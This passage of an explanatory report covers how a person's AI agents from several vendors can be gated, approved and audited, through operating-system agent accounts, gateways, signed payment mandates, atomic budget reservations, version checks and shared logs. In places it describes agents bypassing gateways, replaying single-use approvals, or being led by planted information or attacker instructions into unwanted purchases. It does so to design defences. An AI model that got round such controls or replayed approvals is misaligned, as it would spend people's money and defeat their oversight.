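The gate could be placed in the laptop's operating system, since Agent B runs on the laptop even though it bypasses the gateway. An operating system already controls which program may open which file, and it can apply the same controls to agents if it can tell their actions from the user's.

The gate could be placed in the operating system. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a Windows feature that gives each agent its own Windows account, separate from the person's, and its own session, called an agent workspace. A settings page for each agent offers "Allow always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow" for six common folders, including Documents and Downloads, and controls which connectors the agent may use. Permissions given to one agent don't carry over to another. According to TechSpective's *Windows becoming operating system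 for AI agents* (2025), calls to connectors registered with Windows pass through an operating system component that handles identity, permissions and consent.

For files on one computer, this comes close to a shared gate. If agents from three vendors each ran in a workspace, Maya could open one list and change what each may read. But the feature was a preview in the documentation, last updated in December 2025. It was off by default, and only an administrator could turn it on, which did so for everyone who used the computer. Microsoft named only its own Copilot Actions as using it. The settings also apply to one agent at a time, so they can't set joint limits across agents.

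Microsoft has since extended the idea. According to its *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), Windows can give a contained agent a local or cloud identity and attribute its activity to that identity. Agent 365, Microsoft's management product for organisations, can find other vendors' agents on Windows computers, starting with OpenClaw. GitHub Copilot CLI and Claude Code are to follow. In June, Microsoft also released an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers, in which an agent's developer, rather than Maya, declares which files and network connections the agent may use, and Windows enforces those limits.

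A local agent can run in the user's own session instead of under a separate account. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* gives the example of a programming agent that runs this way, and Windows can tag its processes so that an administrator can tell them apart.

None of this lets the shop see whether Maya or an agent is buying. A separate Windows account normally has its own browser data, so Maya would have to log in to the shop again inside agent B's workspace. Windows could then distinguish B's actions from hers, but the shop would still receive a session in her name.

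The operating system also has trouble recognising a purchase. It can block agent B from connecting to a shop, but the browser encrypts its requests, so an order for a chair looks much like a request for a product page from outside the browser. A gate inside the browser can read both. Zhou and Zhang describe ceLLMate, a research system that intercepts the browser's requests and links actions such as making a purchase to the requests that carry them out. Someone has to define those links for each website and update them when the site changes. The browser would also have to tell B's clicks from Maya's, which is easier if B sends commands through the browser's own interface than if it moves the mouse.

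A gate on a person's device doesn't cover agents that run in a vendor's cloud. When agent A's connector runs on vendor A's servers, its requests go straight to the mail service, even if Maya's laptop is switched off. Browser agents that use a remote browser, like the one in ChatGPT's agent mode, also bypass her laptop. A gate on the laptop wouldn't cover agents on her phone either.

Employers can bring some cloud agents under similar controls with Windows 365 for Agents, which Microsoft (2026) made generally available in June. It lets an agent sign in to and work on a Windows computer in Microsoft's cloud. Visual Studio Magazine's *At Build 2026 Microsoft sets up Windows as an OS* (2026) reports that Microsoft intends agents to use it, under the employer's existing login and device rules, for tasks such as operating websites that lack a reliable programming interface. The service covers only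 agents that the employer sends to it.

### What each place would catch

Suppose that agents A and C run on their vendors' servers and agent B runs on Maya's laptop. The four places would then catch the following actions:

| Agent | Account provider | Identity provider | Gateway | Laptop's system or browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: mail and calendar through a connector | Every request, in A's name if the token includes it | The connection, if the service accepts such grants | Every call, if A has no direct grant | Nothing |
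| B: websites in Maya's browser | Every request, in Maya's name | At most Maya's own login | Nothing | Every page request; purchases if the browser can recognise them |
| C: shopping with a stored card | The charge at the bank, the order at the shop | Nothing | Every payment, if only the gateway holds the card | Nothing |

A gate run by an account provider covers every route into that provider's own service. A gate anywhere else can cover many services, but only some of the routes into them. A single gate for all of Maya's agents would have to be on every route into all her accounts, and no company is in that position.

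If B buys the chair with a gift balance, only the shop and her browser can catch the purchase. If C buys the coat with her card at a different shop, the bank, the second shop and perhaps a gateway can catch it, but her browser can't. No single place can catch both purchases, so none can enforce her budget alone. If B had also paid with her card, the bank would have received both charges and could have enforced the budget by itself.

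The best place depends on the rule. A cap on one card belongs at the bank, and a ban on deleting files belongs in the operating system. A rule about purchases by any means needs several enforcement points that query one decision point. For Maya, these could be a control in her browser for agent B and a gateway for agents A and C. The decision point would have the information from both, and her rule could depend on any of it. The argument about two histories that look the same would still apply to anything these enforcement points don't cover, such as a purchase B made on her phone.

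Each enforcement point would also have to apply the same rule to different material, since the browser handles page requests and the gateway handles tool calls. Zhou and Zhang give a condition for doing this safely:

α(*E*(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧

Here *P* is the rule that Maya approved, and *M*(*P*) is the set of credentials and checks that put it into practice. *E* gives all the effects that those checks still allow, and α translates these effects into the rule's terms. The condition requires every effect on the left to be among those the rule permits, ⟦*P*⟧. If Maya's rule limits "purchases" and the browser doesn't classify one shop's "reserve now, pay later" button as a purchase, an order that the rule forbids can get through. The browser has then broken the condition, even though the decision point returned the correct decision for every request it received.

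Companies have started to sell this combination to employers. EmpowerID claims on its blog that its product consults an AuthZEN decision point both when it issues a Cross App Access grant and when an agent's call reaches its tool gateway. That would cover the connection and the later actions, at least for agents that use the gateway. The blog includes no measurements to support the claim.

A shared decision point also adds a dependency. If it stops responding, every enforcement point must either block all actions or allow them all. Maya might accept an hour-long block on shopping, but not on moving meetings.

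### An employer's agents and a private person's

An employer can make its staff's agents use one route because it controls most of the systems along it. It chooses the identity provider, administers the company's accounts at each service and owns the laptops. It can connect the chat service only to approved agents, require those connections to go through the identity provider and forbid other agents on its computers. Microsoft lets administrators observe what agent accounts do and set policies for agent workspaces and connectors with the tools they already use to manage Windows. South recommends having a dedicated service make authorization decisions and considers this particularly effective inside one trust domain, such as a company.

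Products for employers already cover more than one vendor. Okta for AI Agents has been generally available since April 2026, according to @IT. Biometric Update's *Okta pushes vendor-neutral identity governance for AI agents* reports that the product keeps a registry linking each agent to a human owner, logs tool calls and authorization decisions, and lets an administrator deactivate an agent with one action. Okta says it supports agents built on platforms from Salesforce, ServiceNow and Amazon, with Google's Vertex AI and others planned. The article's demand figures also come from interested sources. Okta's research found agents in more than nine in ten organisations, and the consultancy Gartner predicts that an average Fortune 500 company will use over 150,000 by 2028. Neither figure measures how many of those agents any gate covers.

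Even an employer may not be able to cover every agent. An employee may paste company mail into a personal agent or give that agent her work password. But the employer can discipline her, refuse logins from unknown devices and stop paying for services that don't support its identity provider. SC Media advises security teams to press suppliers to support Cross App Access, because vendors tend to prioritize what customers ask for.

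Maya has little of this power at home. She may be able to turn on Windows' agent accounts on her own laptop, and she can add a gateway to agents that accept her own connectors. But she can't make her bank consult a decision point she has chosen, or make vendor C pay through a gateway instead of storing her card. The Model Context Protocol project describes its standard consent flow, in which the user approves each service separately, as workable for consumers, who decide for themselves what may access their data. It built the central alternative for organisations.

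She can get closer to an employer's position by giving up some of what her agents can do. If she used only agents that accept a gateway, removed their direct grants and deleted her stored cards, the gateway would cover nearly everything they did. She would have to stop using Agent B, and her agents could no longer use shops that are open to agents only through web pages.

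## What a shared approval request contains and how joint limits are enforced

Suppose Maya has a control in her browser for agent B, a gateway for agents A and C, and one decision point that both consult. Agent C tries to buy the $200 coat. The sample request to the decision point named the agent, Maya, the amount and her card, but not the coat or the shop, so C could get approval for a coat and buy something else. If the decision point forwarded the request to Maya, she would have very little to judge it by.

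### What the request has to include

A fuller request has seven fields, and they shouldn't all come from the agent:

| Field | For the coat | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Maya | The token |
| Agent | The copy of agent C that is looking for a winter coat | The token |
| Exact action | Buy one wool coat, size M, from Northside Coats for $200 including delivery | Agent C, with the shop's own offer as a check |
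| Account | Card 1 | Agent C |
| Whether it can be undone | Yes, by returning the coat within 30 days | The shop, or the gate's own list of actions |
| Expiry | 15 minutes after the request | The gate |
| Effect on joint limits | $250 of $600 spent, $150 left afterwards | The gate |

If agent C supplied the last field, it would have to work from its own log, which doesn't include agent B's purchases. An agent following an attacker's instructions could also describe a bank transfer as easy to reverse.

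As a message, with invented field names, the request might look like this:

```json
{
  "id": "request-81",
  "person": "maya",
  "agent": {
    "product": "agent-c",
    "instance": "c-17",
    "task": "Find a winter coat"
  },
  "action": {
    "name": "buy",
    "item": "wool coat, size M",
    "quantity": 1,
    "shop": "northside-coats",
    "total": "200.00",
    "currency": "USD"
  },
  "account": "card-1",
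  "undo": { "possible": true, "how": "return to shop", "days": 30 },
  "expires": 1791385200,
  "joint_limits": [
    {
      "name": "monthly-spending",
      "limit": "600.00",
      "spent": "250.00",
      "reserved": "0.00",
      "left_after": "150.00"
    }
  ]
}
```

Maya would see these fields as a sentence or two, since people who answer many prompts read them less carefully. If agent B had already bought the $200 chair, she would read that the coat would put her $50 over her limit.

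### Describing the action with Rich Authorization Requests

An OAuth scope such as "payments" has no room for the coat or its price. OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests, which the IETF published as RFC 9396 in 2023, adds a parameter for such details. It holds a list of objects, and each object has a "type" that determines its other fields:

```json
{
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "purchase",
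      "actions": ["buy"],
      "identifier": "card-1",
      "item": "wool coat, size M",
      "shop": "northside-coats",
      "total": { "amount": "200.00", "currency": "USD" }
    }
  ]
}
```

Agent C's software sends this to the authorization server with its request for access. The server rejects any type it doesn't recognise. Otherwise it can show Maya the details, and it returns the ones she agreed to with the token. The service that receives the token still has to enforce those details.

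RFC 9396 defines a few common fields, such as "actions" and "identifier", and lets whoever needs a type define it. The "purchase" type is invented here, so Maya's vendors, bank and shops would have to agree on its meaning before one gate could read requests from all of them.

*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent also still ends up with the token. A token that allows C to buy one $200 coat could pay for two if C presented it twice before it expired and nobody counted its uses.

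### Asking Maya on her phone

Agent C may find the coat while Maya is in a meeting and has no browser window open for a consent screen. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID Foundation standard, covers this situation. "Backchannel" means the agent's software contacts the authorization server directly, not through Maya's browser.

1. Agent C's software sends the server a hint that identifies Maya, such as her email address, and a description of what it wants to do. The description can use the format of RFC 9396.
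2. The server replies with a request ID and the number of seconds until the request expires.
3. The server contacts Maya's phone. She unlocks it, reads the request, and approves or refuses.
4. The software collects the result. Depending on the setup, it asks at intervals, waits for a notice that the result is ready, or has the server deliver the tokens.
5. If Maya approved, the software receives a token. If she refused or didn't answer in time, it receives an error.

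When the decision point returns "false" with a note that Maya must approve, CIBA gives the enforcement point a standard way to ask her. The request can include a short "binding message" that appears on both devices, such as a shop's till and the customer's phone, so that the person can match them. Agent C has no screen in front of Maya, so her phone has to show her everything she needs.

If the gateway and the browser control both used the same CIBA server, Maya could answer all three agents in one app. But CIBA doesn't coordinate requests that are waiting at the same time, so two prompts could still show her the same $350 as available.

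### One approval for one operation

Agent C could still get approval for a $200 coat and then pay $260. A cryptographic hash can prevent this. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, and in practice any change to the text changes the string. Maya's phone signs the hash of the request she has read. Before paying, the payment software computes the hash again from the actual payment and stops if the two hashes differ.

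*Provable Authority*, a white paper by Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), executives of the identity company ChainIT, lists what such a hash should cover at a minimum. The list includes the payer and payee, both accounts, the amount and currency, the payment method, the purpose, any fees, the period of validity and a nonce, a value the system uses only once.

Both sides have to write the request exactly the same way before they compute the hash. If one writes "200" and the other "200.00", the hashes differ and a valid payment fails. Yu and colleagues warn that if two different operations can have the same written form, an attacker can swap one for the other without changing the hash.

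A hash alone doesn't prevent repetition, because a second payment with the same details produces the same hash. The software that checks approvals has to record each nonce it accepts and reject any approval that reuses one. If two servers check approvals, they have to share that record, or C could present one approval to both at once.

### Signed mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in 2025, applies these ideas to shopping. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) dates its current version, 0.2, to April 2026. AP2's main element is the mandate, a signed statement of what an agent may buy or pay. The shop receives a Checkout Mandate covering the goods, and the companies that handle the payment receive a Payment Mandate covering the money.

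AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives an example of a purchase that the user approves on the spot. For Maya's coat, it would work like this:

1. Agent C fills a cart, and the shop signs a description of it, including the price.
2. C prepares both mandates. Each contains a hash of the description that the shop signed.
3. A trusted surface, which is a screen that no language model controls, shows Maya the mandates. She confirms with a fingerprint, for example, and the trusted surface signs them.
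4. C sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, the company that supplies her payment details. It checks the mandate and issues a payment token.
5. C gives the shop the token and the Checkout Mandate. The shop compares the mandate with the cart it signed, and its payment processor takes the payment.
6. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

If the shop raised the price after step 3, the new description would have a different hash and the purchase would fail. The signing key may belong to the agent's vendor instead of Maya, in which case the shop relies on the vendor's word that she approved.

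Maya can also approve conditions in advance. An open mandate might allow one of two coats, from three named shops, for at most $200. It contains agent C's public key, so no other agent can use it. When C finds the coat, it signs the final ("closed") mandates with its own key. The shop and the credential provider then check them against Maya's conditions, and either can ask her to approve the purchase herself. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends that an open mandate last no longer than the task needs. One sample mandate in the documentation lasts an hour.

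According to *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026), the first version didn't require whoever checked a mandate to confirm that it hadn't already been used. If an agent repeated a request because the first reply got lost, it could pay twice.

Version 0.2 adds defences, but it relies on the shopping agent to enforce one important rule. After presenting an open mandate, the agent must not present another until it receives a rejection. AP2 requires ordinary code, not the language model, to carry out such checks, but the agent's vendor runs that code, and AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. Aviv and colleagues therefore make it a security requirement that shops and payment companies reject any closed mandate presented a second time.

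A valid signature also doesn't prove that agent C chose well. Aviv and colleagues showed that false information planted before the user signs can lead to a correctly signed mandate for a purchase she didn't intend. They built their own test system because no complete public deployment of AP2 was available.

### What a mandate leaves out

For repeated purchases, AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines a budget condition. Let *a* be the requested amount, *p* the total of earlier payments under this Payment Mandate, and *M* the maximum. The condition holds if

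*a* + *p* ≤ *M*.

Suppose Maya has $350 left to spend this month and gives agents B and C an open mandate each, with a maximum of $350 per mandate. If each agent spends the full $350, every check passes and her spending for the month reaches $950. Agent B's purchases don't count towards *p* in agent C's mandate. They also wouldn't count if B bought through web pages without a mandate.

Maya can't solve this by giving both agents the same mandate, because a mandate contains one agent's key and the current version of AP2 doesn't cover transferring mandates between agents. A credential provider that served both agents could add up their spending. AP2 also allows new kinds of condition if their definitions specify how to evaluate them. In principle, a condition could therefore apply to all of Maya's mandates together, but someone would still have to keep track of the total spending.

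The payment company Dakota keeps such a total for each mandate. Dakota's *Get a mandate's remaining budget* describes a beta feature that shows what an agent has spent, what it has set aside for scheduled payments and what is left. Customers who wanted to change a limit used to have to cancel the mandate and create another, which gave the agent a fresh budget because the total belonged to the old mandate. Dakota now describes a way to amend a mandate without losing the total, so an agent that has spent 9,000 of 10,000 and gets a new limit of 20,000 has 11,000 left. A shared gate could attach the total to Maya's rule, so that replacing an agent's credential or switching vendors wouldn't reset it.

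### Single-use approvals without the shop's help

AP2 works only where shops and payment companies accept mandates. SUDP, the custodian system from the survey by Zhou and Zhang, works with a shop's existing systems because the custodian uses Maya's credentials in the ordinary way.

Yu and colleagues describe an operation in three parts:

*o* = (act, bind, valid)

"Act" contains the type of operation, its target and its details. "Bind" names who may carry it out and, if a secret has to leave the custodian, who may receive it. "Valid" contains an expiry time and the number of times the custodian may carry it out. If Maya approves, her device signs

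β = *H*(label ‖ nonce ‖ *H*(*o*)),

where *H* is a hash function and ‖ joins texts together. The label is a fixed text that prevents the signature from being valid for some other purpose. For the coat, the steps would be:

1. Agent C proposes the purchase, and the custodian creates a nonce that lasts for minutes.
2. Maya's device displays the purchase. If she agrees, it signs β and sends the custodian a key that unlocks the stored card details.
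3. The custodian marks the nonce as used, even if a later check fails. It then checks the expiry time, computes β again from the operation it received and verifies the signature.
4. The custodian unlocks the card details, pays, and returns only the result to agent C.

Because Maya's device supplies the key, a thief who copies the custodian's stored data can't use her card. The allowed number of uses would be one for a payment and could be unlimited for, say, reading an inbox. One signature can also cover a list of operations that her device displays together. If the gate had collected the requests for the chair and the coat, Maya could have seen the total before deciding on both.

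Yu and colleagues prove that SUDP has six of the seven security properties they define. The seventh, protecting secrets in the custodian's memory while it uses them, needs special hardware. Their software adds less than a millisecond to each call. SUDP can't enforce Maya's $600 limit, though, because it counts uses separately for each approval and doesn't add up dollar amounts.

### Reserving money before spending it

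A hotel places a hold on a guest's card at check-in so that the money is still there at check-out. A shared gate can do the same with Maya's budget. Let *L* be her limit, *s* the amount spent and *r* the amount reserved for purchases in progress. When an agent wants to spend *a*, the gate follows these steps:

1. Check whether *a* ≤ *L* − *s* − *r*. If not, refuse or ask Maya.
2. Reserve the money by adding *a* to *r*, and set a time limit.
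3. Let the agent act.
4. If the payment succeeds, confirm it by moving *a* from *r* to *s*. If it fails, release the money by subtracting *a* from *r*.
5. If the agent abandons the purchase, release the money at the time limit.

Steps 1 and 2 have to be atomic, meaning that no other request can come between them. Otherwise both agents could find $350 available before either reserved anything, which is the race from the unprotected case. With atomic reservations, *s* + *r* can't exceed *L*, no matter how many agents make requests.

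| Time | Event | Spent | Reserved | Free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Start | $250 | $0 | $350 |
| 10:01 | Agent B requests $200 for the chair; the gate reserves it | $250 | $200 | $150 |
| 10:02 | Agent C requests $200 for the coat; the gate refuses or asks Maya | $250 | $200 | $150 |
| 10:03 | B pays, and the gate confirms | $450 | $0 | $150 |

If the gate sends Maya a request at 10:02, it shows that B is buying a chair and that the coat would put her $50 over the limit. She can make an exception, raise the limit, or cancel the chair if B hasn't paid yet. If the chair is sold out, the gate releases the $200, and C can try again with $350 available.

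The gate blocks other requests only while it updates the numbers, so Agent C could still buy a $100 scarf while B fills in the form for the chair. CoAgent, by contrast, would hold back a payment until every higher-ranked agent had finished.

The time limit on a reservation needs care because the gate may release money that an agent has already spent. Suppose the gate reserves $200 for the coat at 10:00 with a ten-minute limit. Agent C pays at 10:09, but the confirmation gets lost, and at 10:10 the gate releases the money. Agent B then spends the $350 that appears to be free. When the charge for the coat arrives, Maya has spent $800.

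One way to prevent this is to make the agent's permission to pay expire before the reservation does, so that no payment starts after the release. The gate can also keep the reservation once a payment may have gone out, until the bank reports what happened. Blackburn and colleagues require software to treat a timeout after a possible payment as an unknown outcome and to look the payment up before trying again.

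Reservations also work for rules that aren't about money. For example, "Only one of you replies to the landlord" is a limit of one reply. The first agent to reserve that reply may send it, and the gate refuses the other agent. Neither agent has to agree in advance not to reply.

### Reservations in Provable Authority

Blackburn and colleagues combine reservations with single-use approvals. Their system puts an agent's proposed payment into standard form, checks it against the organisation's rules and reserves the money. It then issues a credential that works only for this payment and lasts seconds to minutes. Before sending the payment, an adapter at the bank or payment company recomputes the payment's hash and marks the credential as used.

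In one worked example, a company's purchasing agent may spend up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. Two requests for $4,000 arrive together when only $5,000 is left for the month. The system handles them one at a time, reserves money for one and refuses the other.

The system also reserves the money while it waits for a person to answer. When the same agent proposes a $50,000 payment to a new supplier, the system provisionally reserves the money, asks two people to approve the same hash, and checks the rules again before it pays. This would keep Maya from getting two prompts that both show $350 available. The gate would reserve $200 for the chair before sending the first prompt, so the second would show $150. But if she didn't look at her phone all afternoon, the $200 would stay reserved until the first prompt expired.

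The paper contains no experiments, and ChainIT sells the products it describes. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that not all existing bank and card systems accept ChainIT's credentials, so the adapter would need an arrangement with each payment company.

### Fixed shares

Maya could avoid shared state by limiting B and C to $300 a month each. AP2's budget condition could enforce this with a separate mandate for each agent.

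Like the earlier $175 shares, these would block some purchases that her real rule allows. On the first of the month, with all $600 free, agent C couldn't buy a $350 bicycle. Agents may also use up their shares at different rates. If agent B made all of the first $250 in purchases, it would have $50 left and couldn't buy the $200 chair, although $350 of the joint budget would be unspent. With *n* agents and equal shares, no agent can make a purchase above *L*/*n*.

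Combining the two methods would suit a gate that sometimes goes offline. The gate could allot each agent $50 in advance, count that money as reserved and require a request for anything more. If the gate stopped responding, the agents could still make small purchases, and the total would stay within Maya's limit.

### Checking versions before saving

Calendars and documents have no balance to reserve, so preventing stale reads and lost updates there takes a different kind of check. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents STORM, a system for programming agents that work on the same files. Every file has a version number, which goes up by one with each change. STORM records which files an agent has read and in which versions. It accepts a change only if

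*v*ᵒᵇˢ(*g*) = *v*ᶜᵘʳ(*g*) for every file *g* that the agent has read,

where *v*ᵒᵇˢ is the version the agent read and *v*ᶜᵘʳ the current one. If a file has changed, STORM rejects the save and sends the agent the current text, so that it can try again. It also briefly reserves the file for the rejected agent, which stops two agents from repeatedly spoiling each other's attempts.

The same check could have stopped agent B from booking Maya's train based on an outdated version of the meeting. If B had read version 4 and agent A had since changed it to version 5, the gate would have rejected the booking. When B tried to pay the railway, the gate would have needed a record of what B had read in the calendar.

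Liu and colleagues compared STORM with giving each agent its own copy of the files and merging the copies afterwards. They used four programming agents and Commit0-Lite, a set of software projects. The table gives the average share of tests passed per project, then the share of all tests passed, which gives large projects more weight.

| Model | One agent | Separate copies | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
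| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4% / 20.7% | 63.8% / 24.6% | 82.5% / 46.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3% / 34.0% | 57.4% / 16.7% | 70.5% / 61.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2% / 26.8% | 44.0% / 18.5% | 63.2% / 32.3% |

STORM beat separate copies on both measures with all three models. Its advantage over a single agent is less clear, because its average score per project was lower with Qwen and DeepSeek. The single agent also had only 100 steps, while STORM's four agents had 80 each and their manager had another 50. The comparison with separate copies doesn't isolate the effect of the version check, because STORM's agents also left comments in the files explaining what each piece of code was for.

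### Announcing plans in advance

Maya's two kettle orders both fitted her budget, and a version check wouldn't have prevented the duplicate if each agent ordered from a different shop. MPAC, a protocol by Qian, Fang and Li (2026), could have caught it, because agents announce their plans before acting. An announcement contains a goal, the things the agent will touch, a priority and an expiry time. A coordinator looks for overlaps and reports them to the agents involved. If nobody resolves a conflict in time, the coordinator blocks further changes to whatever is in dispute.

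For Maya, agent B would announce "buy a kettle" and reserve that entry on the shopping list. When agent C announced the same purchase that evening, the coordinator would find the overlap before C ordered. This works only if both agents describe the purchase in a way the coordinator can match. If B announced "order kitchen equipment" and named only a shop, the coordinator might miss the overlap.

Qian and colleagues designed MPAC for agents that work for different people, such as two engineers or the members of a family, where nobody has authority over all the agents. Maya's case is easier in this respect because she can settle any conflict herself.

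In the main test of MPAC, three agents reviewed related parts of a program. MPAC cut coordination time from 68.65 to 3.02 seconds, or by about 95 percent, and total time from 131.76 to 27.38 seconds. The baseline was agents that worked one after another while a person passed information between them. The test didn't measure how many conflicts MPAC prevents, or how it compares with agents that simply work at the same time.

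### Tests with agents from different vendors

None of the published tests of these designs gave agents from different vendors access to one person's accounts.

| Design | What exists | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Specification and sample code | Attacks on the test system that Aviv and colleagues built |
| SUDP | Specification and basic software | Security proofs and speed |
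| Provable Authority | Description of the system | Nothing published |
| STORM | Working software | Agents built on one framework, with the same model for all agents in a run |
| MPAC | Specification and two versions of the software | Seven demonstrations, all with Claude |

MPAC comes closest to a test of compatibility. Its two versions, in different programming languages, exchanged 14 messages without a formatting error, but the same team wrote both.

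The gap matters less for reservations than for STORM or MPAC, because a gate that controls the payment can block the coat purchase whichever model agent C uses and whatever C does next. With STORM, a rejected agent has to read the new text and make a sensible second attempt, and some models may do this better than others. MPAC needs every vendor to build announcements into its agent, and agent B, which only clicks through web pages, currently has nowhere to send them.

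## A shared record of what each agent did

A shared record can cover actions that no gate checked, because anyone who learns of an action can add it afterwards. If agent C bypasses Maya's gateway and pays with the stored card, the bank can still supply an entry for the charge.

By then Maya has spent the money, so the record is mainly useful for working out what happened and who should put it right. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that she can't cancel. Her agent had passed the job to a booking agency's agent, which had passed it to an airline's. Unless she can connect the records of all three, she can't tell which agent made the mistake or whom to ask for a refund.

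Maya's agents could also read the record before they act. Agent C, working through the shopping list in the evening, would find that agent B had already ordered a kettle. Kühlewind and Birkholz leave this live use out of their design, which is for checking events afterwards. Reading the record wouldn't replace reservations, since two agents that read it at the same moment would both find no kettle order.

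### Activity logs in *Visibility into AI Agents*

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal for such records in *Visibility into AI Agents*, a year before the paper on agent IDs. They wanted regulators, investigators and researchers to be able to find out where, why, how and by whom agents are used. They considered three measures: agent identifiers; real-time monitoring, which flags problems as they happen and doesn't need to store anything; and activity logs, which keep some of an agent's inputs and outputs for later.

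Under this proposal, both the company that runs an agent and the company whose tool it uses would keep logs. The agent company's log is better for understanding how a tool affected the agent's behaviour, and the tool company's log is better for understanding the effects of using the tool. The logs could range from brief summaries to records of everything the agent did, depending on the risk. Companies might have to keep logs long after an agent has stopped, because harm can appear late or the user may have started another agent to continue the same work.

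The 2024 paper presents these measures as options that need more research, and it is mainly about oversight by institutions. Maya, however, is a user reading the logs herself, and she needs to combine the ones that several companies keep about her. The proposal also relies mostly on companies that run agents for their users. If Maya ran a downloaded agent on her own computer, there might be no vendor to keep a log.

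### What each writer knows

Three parties could write entries in Maya's record:

| Writer | What it knows | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent vendor | Maya's instruction, the agent's tool calls, her answers to prompts | Independent proof of the effect; other vendors' agents |
| Account provider | What changed in the account and when | The instruction, the vendor's approval, often the agent's identity |
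| Gateway | The exact call, the decision to allow it, the service's reply | Anything that took another route; most of the conversation |

The vendor can explain why its agent deleted a meeting, and the account provider can confirm the deletion. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore have each party record its own part. The user's side records prompts and approvals, the agent records its actions and any work it hands over, and the service records what it carried out. Separate entries track permission changes, such as a new scope or a revocation.

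Approvals need particular care because the vendor whose agent requests one is often the only party that records Maya's consent. IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), an early version of a draft on agent authorization, says that a confirmation in an agent's own interface is not an authorization by itself and that the agent must tie it to a grant from the authorization server.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example. A firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent emails a document to a press address after someone confirms the action in its chat window. The agent's log contains the confirmation and the mail gateway's log contains the delivery, but the authorization server's log contains no matching grant, which the firm's policy requires. If the authorization server's log is complete, this email disproves the claim.

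When Maya approves a request on her phone through CIBA, the approval leaves a record outside the agent. In its blog post *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation*, Auth0, which sells login software, recommends logging each approval request and its outcome, with an identifier that also appears in the log of the resulting action.

### Two deletions and no meeting

On Tuesday evening Maya finds that Thursday's flat viewing is missing from her calendar. She obtains the logs for that day from vendors A and B and from the calendar service:

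```
Vendor A
12:02   run 7f3        delete_event(evt-88)      approved

Vendor B
09:03   session 5521   calendar page, 6 clicks   done

Calendar service
16:02Z  maya           deleted "Flat viewing"
16:03Z  maya           deleted "Flat viewing"
```

All four entries fall within two minutes, but they appear to be hours apart because vendor A used Maya's time zone, vendor B used the time zone of its servers in California, and the calendar service used UTC (marked "Z"). Even after converting the times, Maya can't match the entries. Vendor A's log has an event number where the calendar's has a title. Agent B's six clicks may have deleted something or only opened a few pages. Both deletions carry Maya's name, so she may have made one herself on her phone.

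Reid and colleagues call this a broken attribution chain: each organisation has logged its own side, but nobody can join the logs. Here are the same events with an agent identifier, a task identifier that all the systems share, a reference to the approval, and accurate clocks set to UTC:

| Time | Written by | Agent | Task | Event | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16:01:12 | Vendor B | B | t-52 | Maya: "The viewing is in my calendar twice, delete one" | |
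| 16:01:40 | Calendar service | B | t-52 | Read evt-88 and evt-91 | |
| 16:01:49 | Calendar service | A | t-17 | Read evt-88 and evt-91 | |
| 16:02:05 | Authorization server | A | t-17 | Maya approved deleting evt-88 | ap-6 |
| 16:02:09 | Calendar service | A | t-17 | Deleted evt-88 | ap-6 |
| 16:03:31 | Calendar service | B | t-52 | Deleted evt-91 | None |

Task t-17 came from an instruction Maya gave agent A in August to keep her calendar free of duplicates. The viewing was in the calendar twice, and each agent deleted one copy. This is write skew again, like the two programs that each took a different doctor off call. Maya can restore one entry and cancel the August instruction. If she had deleted the second copy herself on her phone, the row for that deletion would have contained no agent or task.

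Maya can see the cause from the two rows that record reads. Without them, she would know which agent deleted which entry, but not that B was relying on a page from before A's deletion. Recording everything an agent reads would make the record far larger and more revealing, so reads might be kept only for tasks that later change something.

Kühlewind and Birkholz propose putting the shared identifier, which they call a trace ID, in the access token or in a line added to each request. Every system copies the ID into its own log, so no central company has to match the entries. Agent B has no token of its own, so the control in Maya's browser would have to supply the ID.

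### Minimum fields

The reconstruction depends on eight fields:

| Field | For the first deletion | What Maya learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Maya | Whose rules apply |
| Agent | Agent A, copy a-3 | Whether an agent acted, and which one |
| Task and previous event | t-17, after approval ap-6 | Which instruction led to the action |
| Action and its details | Delete evt-88 | Which of the two entries went |
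| Grant or approval | ap-6 | Whether she had agreed |
| Result | Deleted | Whether the attempt succeeded |
| Time | 6 October 2026, 16:02:09 UTC | What came before and after |
| Writer | Calendar service | Whose account she is relying on |

Current drafts tend to leave out details of the action. According to Zhao, the IETF draft that grew out of *AI-Auth* sets seven minimum fields. These include the requested action but not the values that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. The sample action record from Kühlewind and Birkholz likewise contains the operation "create_event" but doesn't identify the event. If an entry recorded only that agent B had sent an email, Maya couldn't tell whether her job offer had gone to the landlord.

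### Signatures and hash chains

A company may have reasons to change its log after an expensive mistake. If it signs each entry, others can check who wrote the entry and whether it has changed since. But the company can still delete an entry, or replace it with a different one and sign that.

A hash chain makes removal easier to detect. Each entry *e* gets a value that depends on the entry and on the value before it:

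*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *H*(*e*ᵢ))

Changing or removing an entry changes every later value. But vendor A could recompute those values for its own log, and the altered chain would pass every check. To catch this, someone else has to keep a recent value, known as a checkpoint. If vendor A sent Maya its latest value every evening, it couldn't rewrite Monday's log on Tuesday without creating a mismatch with the value she holds. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise cautions that an append-only log doesn't by itself remove the need to trust its operator.

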